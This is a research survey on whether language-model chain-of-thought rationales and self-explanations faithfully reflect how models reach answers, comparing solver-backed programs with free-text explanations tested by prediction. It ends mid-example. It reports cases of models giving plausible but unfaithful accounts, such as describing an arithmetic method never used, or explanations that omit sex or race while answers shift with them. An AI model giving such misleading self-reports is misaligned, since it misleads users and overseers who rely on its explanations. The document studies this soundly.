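# Solver-backed rationales and free-text self-explanations in language models: the trade-off between faithfulness and generality

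## What makes a rationale faithful

Large language models usually do better on questions with several steps if the prompt has them write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. A chain of thought reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but sometimes it plainly isn't one. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) includes an example from a collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. John plans to sell all his toys and spend the money on video games. He has 13 lego sets, which sell for $15 each. He buys eight games at $20 each and has $5 left over. How many lego sets does he still own? In its chain of thought, the model calculates that 13 sets bring in $195 and that eight games cost $160, then adds the leftover $5 to the $195 to get $200. It then gives the answer as 0, which doesn't follow from those steps.

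The right answer is 2. John spent $160 and kept $5, so he took in $165, which is the price of eleven sets. The mistake matters less here than the fact that the model's answer, 0, doesn't follow from its reasoning. No step yields 0, and the last number reached is 200. The 0 may have come from the opening of the question, since selling all his toys would leave John with none, but nothing in the written steps could confirm this.

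A *rationale* is any text or program, such as a chain of thought, that a model produces as the reasons for its answer. A *self-explanation* is a free-text rationale, written before or after the answer, in which the model accounts for its own output. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) count chains of thought as self-explanations. In a simple example of theirs, John has five apples and gives Jane two, and the model writes that he starts with five, that 5 − 2 = 3, and that three remain. The explanation leaves nothing out, but it would look the same if the model had produced the 3 from memory without using the steps.

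### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

The usual definitions come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. They illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns to explain a model's decisions by imitating explanations that people wrote. This training makes the generator's explanations sound right but does nothing to ensure that they reflect what the model computed.

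In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, but the result is still good evidence that the model's plausible explanation described a procedure it had not used.

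Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. For example, a system might highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because the highlights would show them which answers to trust, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

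*Correctness* is also separate from faithfulness. It concerns whether the answer is right and, for a rationale, whether its statements are true. Lyu and colleagues report a case in which a language model had to say whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. Its rationale falsely stated that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. A separate program then computed the answer from the rationale and returned "True", which is right. The rationale is faithful despite the false statement, because the answer came from it. In the addition example, the sum is correct but the model's account of how it got the sum is unfaithful.

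Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, tried to count how often these combinations occur. They collected chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, general facts, mathematics and biology, and two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

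In these figures, nearly a quarter of the correct answers came with an unfaithful chain and almost half of the wrong answers came with a faithful one, so accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. The exact proportions are less reliable, because the labels depend on the kind of human judgment that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or one-sided justification, and their close agreement shows only that they saw the same signs. They would probably have labelled the carry-the-1 explanation faithful, because it has none of these signs.

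### The path around the rationale

A diagram of the situation has three points: the question Q, the rationale C and the answer A. One path runs from Q to C to A, so the question shapes the rationale and the rationale determines the answer. Another runs directly from Q to A. If the 0 in the lego problem did come from the words about selling all the toys, the model reached it by the direct path, without using the arithmetic.

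Ordinary text generation leaves the direct path open. The model writes C fragment by fragment with Q in view, then writes A with both Q and C in view. Leaving aside the wording of the instruction, the formula in *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) comes to this:

p(C, A | Q) = p(C | Q) × p(A | Q, C)

The question appears in the last factor. Closing the direct path would mean replacing that factor with p(A | C), so that the question could influence the answer only through the rationale. A prompt to think step by step adds C to the text the model can draw on but leaves the question there, so the direct path stays open.

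A rationale that can influence the answer does not necessarily do so. Bao and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, distinguish several causal structures, which start from the instruction rather than the question used in the diagram above. In a *causal chain*, the rationale alone determines the answer. In a *common cause* structure, the instruction produces both the rationale and the answer, and neither affects the other. Left-to-right generation has the structure they call *full connection*, with every arrow present, and a model with that structure can behave like any of the simpler ones. A reader has trouble telling which one it is behaving like, because a common-cause rationale can look sound unless it happens to contradict its answer. The lego example is useful because its rationale does contradict its answer.

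In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) derive three requirements for a faithful rationale from the diagram. It should be *sufficient*, meaning that someone who knows C has little uncertainty left about A (H(A | C) is low). It should be *complete*, meaning that once C is known, the question adds almost no information about A (I(Q; A | C) ≈ 0). And it should be *necessary*, meaning that A depends causally on C. The lego rationale is not sufficient, since a reader who saw only the steps would never guess 0. The apple rationale is clearly sufficient, but whether it is necessary remains unknown.

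Necessity is the difficult condition, because no collection of transcripts can establish it. An *association* means that two things vary together, as when sound rationales tend to accompany right answers. In an *intervention*, researchers change one thing, hold other conditions fixed, and check whether the second thing changes too. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, intervened on the rationale, for instance by inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness.

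Such interventions suggest that models do use the direct path, at least on easy questions. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) on four tasks with two possible answers each. For questions the models had answered correctly, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. When they instead swapped in a chain with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. So on this task the models used both paths. They could mostly answer without a rationale, but they often followed a bad one.

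Cox and colleagues also used a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer from its internal state, just before the reasoning began. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three of the tasks, the AUC was above 0.9 for every model, except for one model on one task. On logical deduction, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Writing out the steps also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. More of the answer seems to form during the rationale when a question needs working out.

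A readable answer is only an association, though, and Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* how it can mislead. They probed a model partway through its reasoning, just before it named a candidate that would not be its final answer. The probe recovered the upcoming candidate 97% of the time and the final answer 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe may therefore detect the candidate the model is about to name rather than a settled choice. The pattern reversed with another model, task and type of probe, so it does not hold generally. It also bears less directly on a probe applied before any reasoning exists.

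Cox and colleagues also pushed the internal state along the direction the probe had found, and answers flipped more often than under equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. But they kept pushing while the model wrote its rationale, so the effect could have reached the answer through C. In one case the altered chain contained the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and the wrong answer followed from it. The ellipsis test is cruder but gives better evidence for the direct path.

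### Closing the path or leaving it open

One way to close the direct path is to have the language model write the rationale as a program or a set of logical formulas. A *solver*, a deterministic program such as a Python interpreter or a logic engine, then runs it and returns the answer. The solver receives C but not Q, so the question can affect the answer only through what the model wrote. Lyu and colleagues' Faithful CoT system works this way. If the lego steps had been a program, the output would still have been wrong, at 200, but the program would have shown the faulty addition that produced it. *Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". In the terms used here, that condition concerns correctness, since the answer follows from the program whether or not the program captures the question.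 The limitation is that someone or something must first turn the question into a program, and many questions are hard to express as one.

A solver computes the answer from the rationale, whereas a *step checker* only tests whether the written steps follow from one another and leaves the model to supply the answer. Both are called *verifiers*, but only the solver prevents the model from answering without using the rationale.

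The other approach is to leave open the direct path from question to answer and measure how informative the rationale is. Ordinary language can accompany any question, and the direct path is sometimes useful. Cox and colleagues give the example of a model whose scratchpad contains a mistake. Most people would want the model to ignore the mistake and answer correctly, even though its answer would then not come from the reasoning shown. Measurement also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that any explanation simplifies, so a strict standard will eventually fail every method, and that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Researchers have tried to measure faithfulness by checking whether people who read an explanation can predict the model's answers to altered questions,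 by planting a hint in the question to see whether the explanation mentions it, and by erasing a stated step from the model's weights to see whether the answer changes.

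## The case for computing the answer from the rationale

If the program that produces an answer is also the explanation, the answer depends on the explanation. An ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee this, even from a fairly strong model. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes GPT-4 judging from a few premises whether platypuses are reptiles, with "true", "false" and "uncertain" as the possible answers. The model wrote that nothing in the premises suggested they were, which points to "uncertain", but then answered "false". The researchers saw this kind of mistake often. A theorem prover working from the same premises could only have returned "uncertain".

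### From question to program to answer

Faithful CoT works in two stages. In the first, which Lyu and colleagues call translation, a language model reads the question along with a few worked examples and writes a rationale that mixes ordinary language with code. The model uses ordinary language to split the question into smaller ones, note which of them depend on others, and give a reason for each answer. For example, if a car park has three cars and two more arrive, the number of cars at the start and the number that arrive are independent questions, and the final total depends on both. Under each small question, the model writes the code that answers it. In the second stage, problem solving, a solver runs the code without the language model's involvement.

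The programming language varies with the task. The model translates arithmetic problems into Python and some general-knowledge questions into Datalog, a language for stating facts and the rules that connect them. It translates chores for a household robot into a language for planning problems, and a planning program then works out the sequence of actions.

Lyu (2024), in *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same system, uses the question of whether a pear would sink in water. The model breaks this into two smaller questions, one about the density of a pear and one about the density of water. It answers both from memory, turns the answers into Datalog facts, and adds a condition for the final answer. In simplified notation, and with 0.6 as a plausible figure for the pear, the program looks like this:

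```
# 1. What is the density of a pear?  (g/cm3)
Has_density("pear", 0.6)
# 2. What is the density of water?  (g/cm3)
Has_density("water", 1)
# The pear sinks if it is denser than water.
Answer: density of pear > density of water
```

The solver compares 0.6 with 1 and returns "no". If someone changes the 0.6 to 1.2 and runs the program again, it will always return "yes". If they made the same edit in a chain of thought, the model might still answer "no" from memory.

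In symbols, the guarantee is

A = S(C)

where S is the solver, C the rationale and A the answer. This meets all three of the requirements that Jia, Benton and Easley set for a faithful rationale, since the program alone produces the answer. The answer depends on the program as a whole, though. A line that sets a variable no later line uses has no effect on the answer, however relevant it looks.

The guarantee doesn't cover the comments, because the solver skips them. If a comment gives the pear's density as 0.6 and the code has 1.2, the solver uses 1.2. Strictly speaking, C is only the code, so someone who reads just the comments is trusting the model to have described its code correctly. The equation also doesn't cover how the model came to write this program and not another, which remains opaque.

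Hiding the question from the component that computes the answer does not by itself guarantee faithfulness. Lyu describes earlier systems in which one neural network produces a rationale and a second predicts the answer from the rationale alone. The second network can still rely on features that no reader would count as reasons, such as the number of words in the rationale. In tasks about whether one sentence implies another, it can predict the label from the phrase "X is a type of Y" without checking whether X is a type of Y. Lyu therefore advises caution about calling any system faithful by construction. The claim is easier to defend when a Python interpreter or a logic engine computes the answer, because it follows fixed, public rules. Anyone can rerun the program, or work through a short one by hand, and get the same result.

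### What running the program adds

Several groups built systems of this kind at about the same time. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), the model writes Python that spells out a calculation step by step. In *SatLM* (2023), the model states the constraints on a solution, and a satisfiability solver looks for values that meet them. *LINC* translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some", and passes them to the theorem prover Prover9. *Logic-LM* uses four types of solver for different types of logic problem. In the last three systems, the rationale describes the problem and the solver does the deduction, so a reader can see what the answer follows from but not necessarily how.

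Lyu and colleagues tested Faithful CoT with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, always taking the model's most probable output. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, Faithful CoT got 72.3% right, compared with 63.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. On CLUTRR, a set of questions about how two family members are related, Faithful CoT got 58.9% and the ordinary chain of thought 48.5%. Faithful CoT did worse than the ordinary chain of thought on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

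To find out where the gains came from, they removed the solver, so the model had to write the program and then supply the answer itself. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) distinguishes *planning*, extracting the variables from a question and setting out how they relate, from *execution*, deriving the answer from that plan. Without the solver, the language model did both, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points, to about 21.5%. Gao and colleagues list 19.7% for Codex when it answers with no reasoning. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but writing the program seems to have helped the model very little when no solver ran it.

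On SayCan, a set of requests to a household robot, removing the solver raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The answers there are short lists of actions, which a language model can probably write as well as a planner can. But the GSM8K result is not specific to arithmetic. In a similar comparison on logic problems, Olausson and colleagues had the model write formulas and then give its own verdict, which did not appear to improve on answering directly. Writing in a formal language seems to do little for accuracy unless a solver executes what the model writes.

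In arithmetic, the reason to compute the answer from the rationale is that models could set up a problem correctly and then get the sum wrong. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of GSM8K by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% with an ordinary chain of thought, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% when it wrote Python for an interpreter to run. In 16 of the 25 chains of thought they checked, the wording was nearly identical to the chain for the original question, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in the calculation rather than the plan.

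These results are dated, and the accuracy advantage was already uneven with GPT-4 in 2023. LINC raised GPT-4's score on ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles, by 26 points over chain of thought. On FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more natural language, LINC scored 72.5% and chain of thought 75.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On PrOntoQA, another synthetic set, GPT-4 scored 98.8% with chain of thought and 83.2% with *Logic-LM*. As models get better at calculation and deduction, they have less to gain from using a solver. But A = S(C) holds however capable the model is, so the case for solvers now rests mainly on faithfulness.

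System builders have sometimes loosened the guarantee to get better answers. LINC samples ten translations of each problem and takes the most common verdict. Each verdict follows from its own formulas, but a vote decides the final answer. When Logic-LM's formulas won't run, it falls back on an ordinary chain of thought, which carries no guarantee. With GPT-4 this happened on about a fifth of the FOLIO problems. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) combines several kinds of solver, and *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes some of the logical constraints when the language model has made mistakes in translation. This may lead to a correct answer, but the answer then no longer has to agree with everything the model wrote.

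### Editing a checklist, a query or a trace

Many people who build applications assume that a good model will follow its own structured rationale without a solver to force it. They have the model fill in a checklist or grading rubric before it decides, and they expect that correcting the checklist will correct the decision. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

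The researchers chose four benchmarks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the structure, so every edit to the structure implies exactly one new answer. In one of these, CRUXEval, the model predicts what a short Python function will return. It first writes a trace that lists the value of each variable line by line. For example, if the function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, an input of 3 gives y = 4 in the trace and an answer of 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7 and have the model continue from there. The edited trace implies an answer of 14, but a model that uses the original function and input instead will output 8 again.

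Some edits, like this one, spoil a correct structure, while others correct a wrong one. RiceChem, a task of grading students' chemistry answers, has an example of each. In the first, Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers flipped one item, it gave a 6. In the second, the model marked four items true and gave a 6, although its instructions defined the grade as the number of true items. When the researchers put in the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave a 2. Somov and colleagues present this as a successful correction, and the edit did work, but the original grade did not follow from the original checklist, which repeats the lego problem.

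Their first measure is the share of questions on which the model's answer agrees with its own structure before any edit. With S now standing for the fixed rule, C for the structure and A for the model's answer, it is

F_ID = (1/N) × Σ 1[A_i = S(C_i)]

where N is the number of questions and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. This turns the solver's guarantee into a frequency. The second measure also requires agreement after the edit. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the answer that the model gives to it:

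F_Strong = (1/N) × Σ 1[A_i = S(C_i) and A*_i = S(C*_i)]

When a solver computes the answer directly from the structure, both measures equal 1 by definition. The averages below cover all twelve models, each answering without a tool.

| Benchmark and task | Structure | Edit | F_ID | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grade a chemistry answer | True/false checklist | Flip items | 63.3% | 45.6% |
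| AVeriTeC: check a claim | Yes/no answers to smaller questions | Flip answers | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| TabFact: check a statement against a table | Query over the table | Change a column or operator | 29.2% | 21.9% |
| CRUXEval: predict a function's output | Trace of variable values | Change a value | 46.3% | 22.8% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap between the two measures of around 18 to 23 points on every benchmark except TabFact. (They seem to have left out the largest model; including it raises the upper figure to 24.) The gap on TabFact is only about 7 points because the models' answers there mostly disagreed with their own queries before any edit, which left little agreement for an edit to break. Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on TabFact because its answers never matched its queries.

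The CRUXEval results are the most informative because they get worse as the Qwen models get larger. Qwen-3 1.7B agreed with its own trace 26% of the time before the edit and 13% of the time both before and after, a gap of 13 points. For the 235-billion-parameter version, the figures were 74% and 16%, a gap of 58 points. The larger model is clearly better at predicting what code does, and it probably works from the function itself instead of the altered trace. On RiceChem, where the checklist helps models reach the grade, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points. Capable models seem to follow a structure only when they need it.

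Models were also more likely to follow an edit that spoiled a correct structure than one that repaired a wrong structure. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix a model's decisions by fixing its checklist, because they would be relying on the edits that models were less likely to follow.

Firmer instructions did not help reliably. Somov and colleagues told the models that the structure might have been altered and should take priority over the original question. In the strongest version, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense. For Qwen-3 8B, this raised F_Strong on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.63 but lowered it on AVeriTeC from 0.31 to 0.21.

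Training had a larger effect. The researchers used *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the rejected one kept the original answer. On RiceChem, F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B rose from 0.52 to 0.73. But F_ID rose by about as much, from 0.63 to 0.86, so the gap between them did not shrink, and the model may mainly have learned to add up checklists correctly. On AVeriTeC, training made the same model more accurate (from 63% to 92%) and more consistent with its checklists (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but no more responsive to changes in them (F_Strong slipped from 0.31 to 0.29).

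### Handing the decision to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had a tool perform the last step instead of the model. Eight of the models still wrote the checklist, query or trace, but they had to pass it to the tool, which applied the fixed rule. The tool's output counted as the model's answer. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between the two measures fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on RiceChem, Gemma-2 2B with a gap of 26 points and Falcon-3 3B with 18. Both had trouble putting the checklist into the form the tool required.

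This result is partly true by construction. The tool applies the same rule that defines the right answer, so the model can only go wrong when copying the structure into the call. A = S(C) therefore already implies near-perfect agreement for any model that copies accurately. The experiment does show that models rarely copy their original checklist instead of the edited one. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for Qwen-3 8B's gap on AVeriTeC without the tool: 41 points in its main results and 63 in its discussion of the tool.

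It is also unclear why the models failed without the tool. Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from the difficulty of applying the rule, rather than from models bypassing the structure. They conclude the opposite about CRUXEval, where they think the models were bypassing the trace. The tool experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the tool both does the calculation for the model and stops it from bypassing the structure. The trend with model size is better evidence. If difficulty were the whole problem on CRUXEval, the largest Qwen model should have followed edits best, but it was among the worst.

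Using the tool lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, but barely changed it on RiceChem. Some of the loss probably comes from badly formed calls. The rest is to be expected, since a model that can't answer directly can no longer reach the right answer despite a mistaken query. On AVeriTeC, models that answered without a checklist averaged 82%.

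Someone who favours solvers can accept that a faulty line in the rationale leads to a wrong answer, because the reader can at least see which line to fix. A rationale that contradicts its answer is no use for checking it, even when the answer is right.

### Auditing and correcting one decision

The people who make this case mostly have in mind someone who wants to know what a single decision rests on and needs to be able to change it if something is wrong. Somov and colleagues' examples are a doctor correcting an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher adjusting a score on a rubric. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also describes solver-based methods as attractive for applications that need high reliability, but warns that small errors in translation can badly affect the results.

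Lyu illustrates the advantage with two scam detectors. Both miss a message, apparently from someone's manager, asking them to buy Apple gift cards for a presentation. The first detector is a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no checks. Its owner can follow the message down the tree, find that no check looks for gift cards, and add one. The second is a neural network, and its owner can't see where it went wrong by looking inside it. For each question, a solver-backed rationale gives the user of a language model something closer to the decision tree.

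Correcting a program requires finding the faulty line first. Lyu tested whether language models could correct their own output in four steps: judge whether it is right, say what is wrong with it, edit it, and produce a new answer. This did not improve accuracy, even when the models had explanations to work with, including ones in the Faithful CoT format. The models had the most trouble with the first two steps. A solver ensures that a correction takes effect, but in Lyu's tests the diagnosis still had to come from outside the model.

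## The case for free-text explanations tested by prediction

A language model will say whether a particular employee is about to resign and explain its answer in a paragraph, even though nobody has a reliable program that a solver could run to decide the question. People who defend such explanations usually accept that nothing guarantees that the answer follows from the reasons. They argue that a faithful explanation should still help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. If the model writes that an employee will probably leave because she has only just joined, an observer would expect a different answer about a similar employee who has been there for five years, and can check by asking the model.

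A *counterfactual question* is an altered version of the original question, and *simulatability* is how well an observer who has read the explanation predicts the model's answers to such questions. The test needs only questions and answers, so researchers can run it on commercial models whose weights they can't inspect.

### Precision and "generality"

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for free-text explanations. In its simplest example, a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader about how it decides.

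GPT-4 made a mistake of this kind. When asked whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork for religious reasons. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no". The explanation was coherent and its background facts were right, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

Chen and colleagues had language models write several counterfactual questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question, and the researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer. They calculated two measures from the rest:

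precision = share of questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

"Generality" here means the diversity of the questions that one explanation covers, which is narrower than the range of questions an approach can handle. For example, "humans do not consume meat" covers more diverse questions than "Muslims do not consume pork".

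On yes/no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. Chains of thought did not do much better than explanations written after the answer. Precision was also unrelated to plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people approve of might not make the explanations more predictive. The low precision doesn't seem to come from an insensitive test, because precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen.

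It is hard to say how bad 80% is, though, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations. The explanations helped a lot if readers would otherwise have got 60% right, but added nothing if they would have got 80% right anyway.

### The gain from reading an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured that difference. They also wanted a test that would keep working as models improved, and prediction works even when the model makes no mistakes. Tests based on misleading hints planted in a question have nothing to detect when the model ignores the hints, as newer models increasingly do.

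Six of their seven datasets are tables in which each row describes a person, such as a heart patient, a bank customer or an employee. The researchers turned each row into a short description and asked a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The counterfactual question came from another row of the same table that differed from the first in at most two features. They first sorted numbers such as ages into bands, which makes close matches easier to find. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups.

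Using real rows avoids some problems with invented questions. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced an executive on an entry-level salary and a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answers about such people reveal little about its usual criteria. Questions that are too far from the original cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. Its explanation doesn't help anyone predict how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill unless they also know the weight it would give for a dollar bill.

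A second language model, the *predictor*, then reads the original description, the first model's answer and the new description, and predicts the first model's answer to the new question. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The prompt tells the predictor to follow the other model's judgment even where it disagrees. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results of five predictors and calculated the *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG:

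NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30. The NSG is therefore 0.30, which means a net 30% reduction in the predictor's errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't change accuracy, and a negative value means it lowered accuracy.

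Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and every model's explanations helped the predictors. The predictors were right 64% to 75% of the time before reading the explanation, depending on the model, and 70% to 82% afterwards. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored higher than GPT-5.2 (34.7%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (28.4%).

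For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation written for the user with the chain of thought behind it. The explanation was about a fifth as long but helped the predictors more. A short explanation written for a reader can apparently convey more about a model's criteria than its full chain of thought, which supports the case for self-explanations.

NSG varied widely by subject: it was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. Even someone who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of only 77.8%. Its explanations reached 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

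### Explanations that mislead every predictor

For 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors gave the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations *highly misleading*. In one Moral Machines dilemma, a car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited a principle of not taking active measures to harm people, and GPT-5.2 argued that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, both models chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

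Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation when it predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned over $50,000 a year. It wrote at length about her occupation but didn't mention her race or marital status. For a black, divorced woman with the same job, age, hours and education, it predicted an income of $50,000 or less.

The wider pattern doesn't support reading such cases as attempts to hide a bias, though they look like it. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation had changed between the two questions, but not when race, sex or age had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the features that matter to the task.

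The 5% to 15% figure probably overstates the harm explanations do, because it counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, including those in which they would have been wrong without it. Bad explanations are still a serious problem for the person in the solver-backed case who wants to audit a single decision, because nothing in the text distinguishes them from good ones. The model's stated confidence may help a little. Across all the models, explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, although it was rarely low. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

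### Changing the follow-up questions

One objection is that the result depends on which counterfactual questions the researchers choose. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this by keeping the explanations fixed and varying the questions. They created seven sets of follow-up questions from the general-knowledge questions in StrategyQA. Language models wrote three of the sets. The other four used specific edits based on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, such as replacing "car" with "sports car", changing "all birds" to "some birds", adding a relevant fact, or overturning an assumption in the question.

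Explanations raised accuracy for both language models used as predictors, by about 30 points on average for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger one. The weaker predictor usually gained most from questions with a replaced word, while changes like "all" to "some" were among the most helpful for the stronger one. Some of the weaker predictor's improvement may have come from being more willing to guess. The predictors could decline to guess, and before seeing any explanations the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

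Hong and Roth also recruited 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would also judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

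This is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to give explanations to users, because the participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. It also weakens the case for using language models in place of human participants. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied nearly as often as people agreed with each other, at least on StrategyQA. But in Hong and Roth's study, the model's predictions matched the participants' only about 60% of the time. Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors, so the gains they report don't show that people would benefit as much.

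Most of these tests involve a choice between two answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to longer outputs, where nobody could predict the exact wording. It broke each explanation into separate points and checked whether the points that applied to a new input appeared in the new output. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, its summary of a story about the Olympics should mention the opening ceremony.

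In a small study with human annotators, the precision of GPT-4 Turbo's explanations was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical advice, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the output. The difference was similar in a larger automated comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3, where precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for news and 0.46 to 0.66 for medicine. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict because it can depend on one detail. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if they mention taking a high-caffeine supplement, it might tell them to stop taking it.

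Like Chen and colleagues, they did not measure what people could predict without the explanation. The omission matters more here because they told the models to describe their summaries in general terms, and most readers would expect a news summary to include the key event even if the explanation didn't mention it. The medical figures have a different weakness, since GPT-4 Turbo correctly divided only 57% of the medical explanations into points, compared with 96% of the news ones.

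The choice of questions made the most difference in Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They started mainly from real conversations between users and chatbots and had another model search the responses for unexpected behaviour. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain some code containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
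}
```

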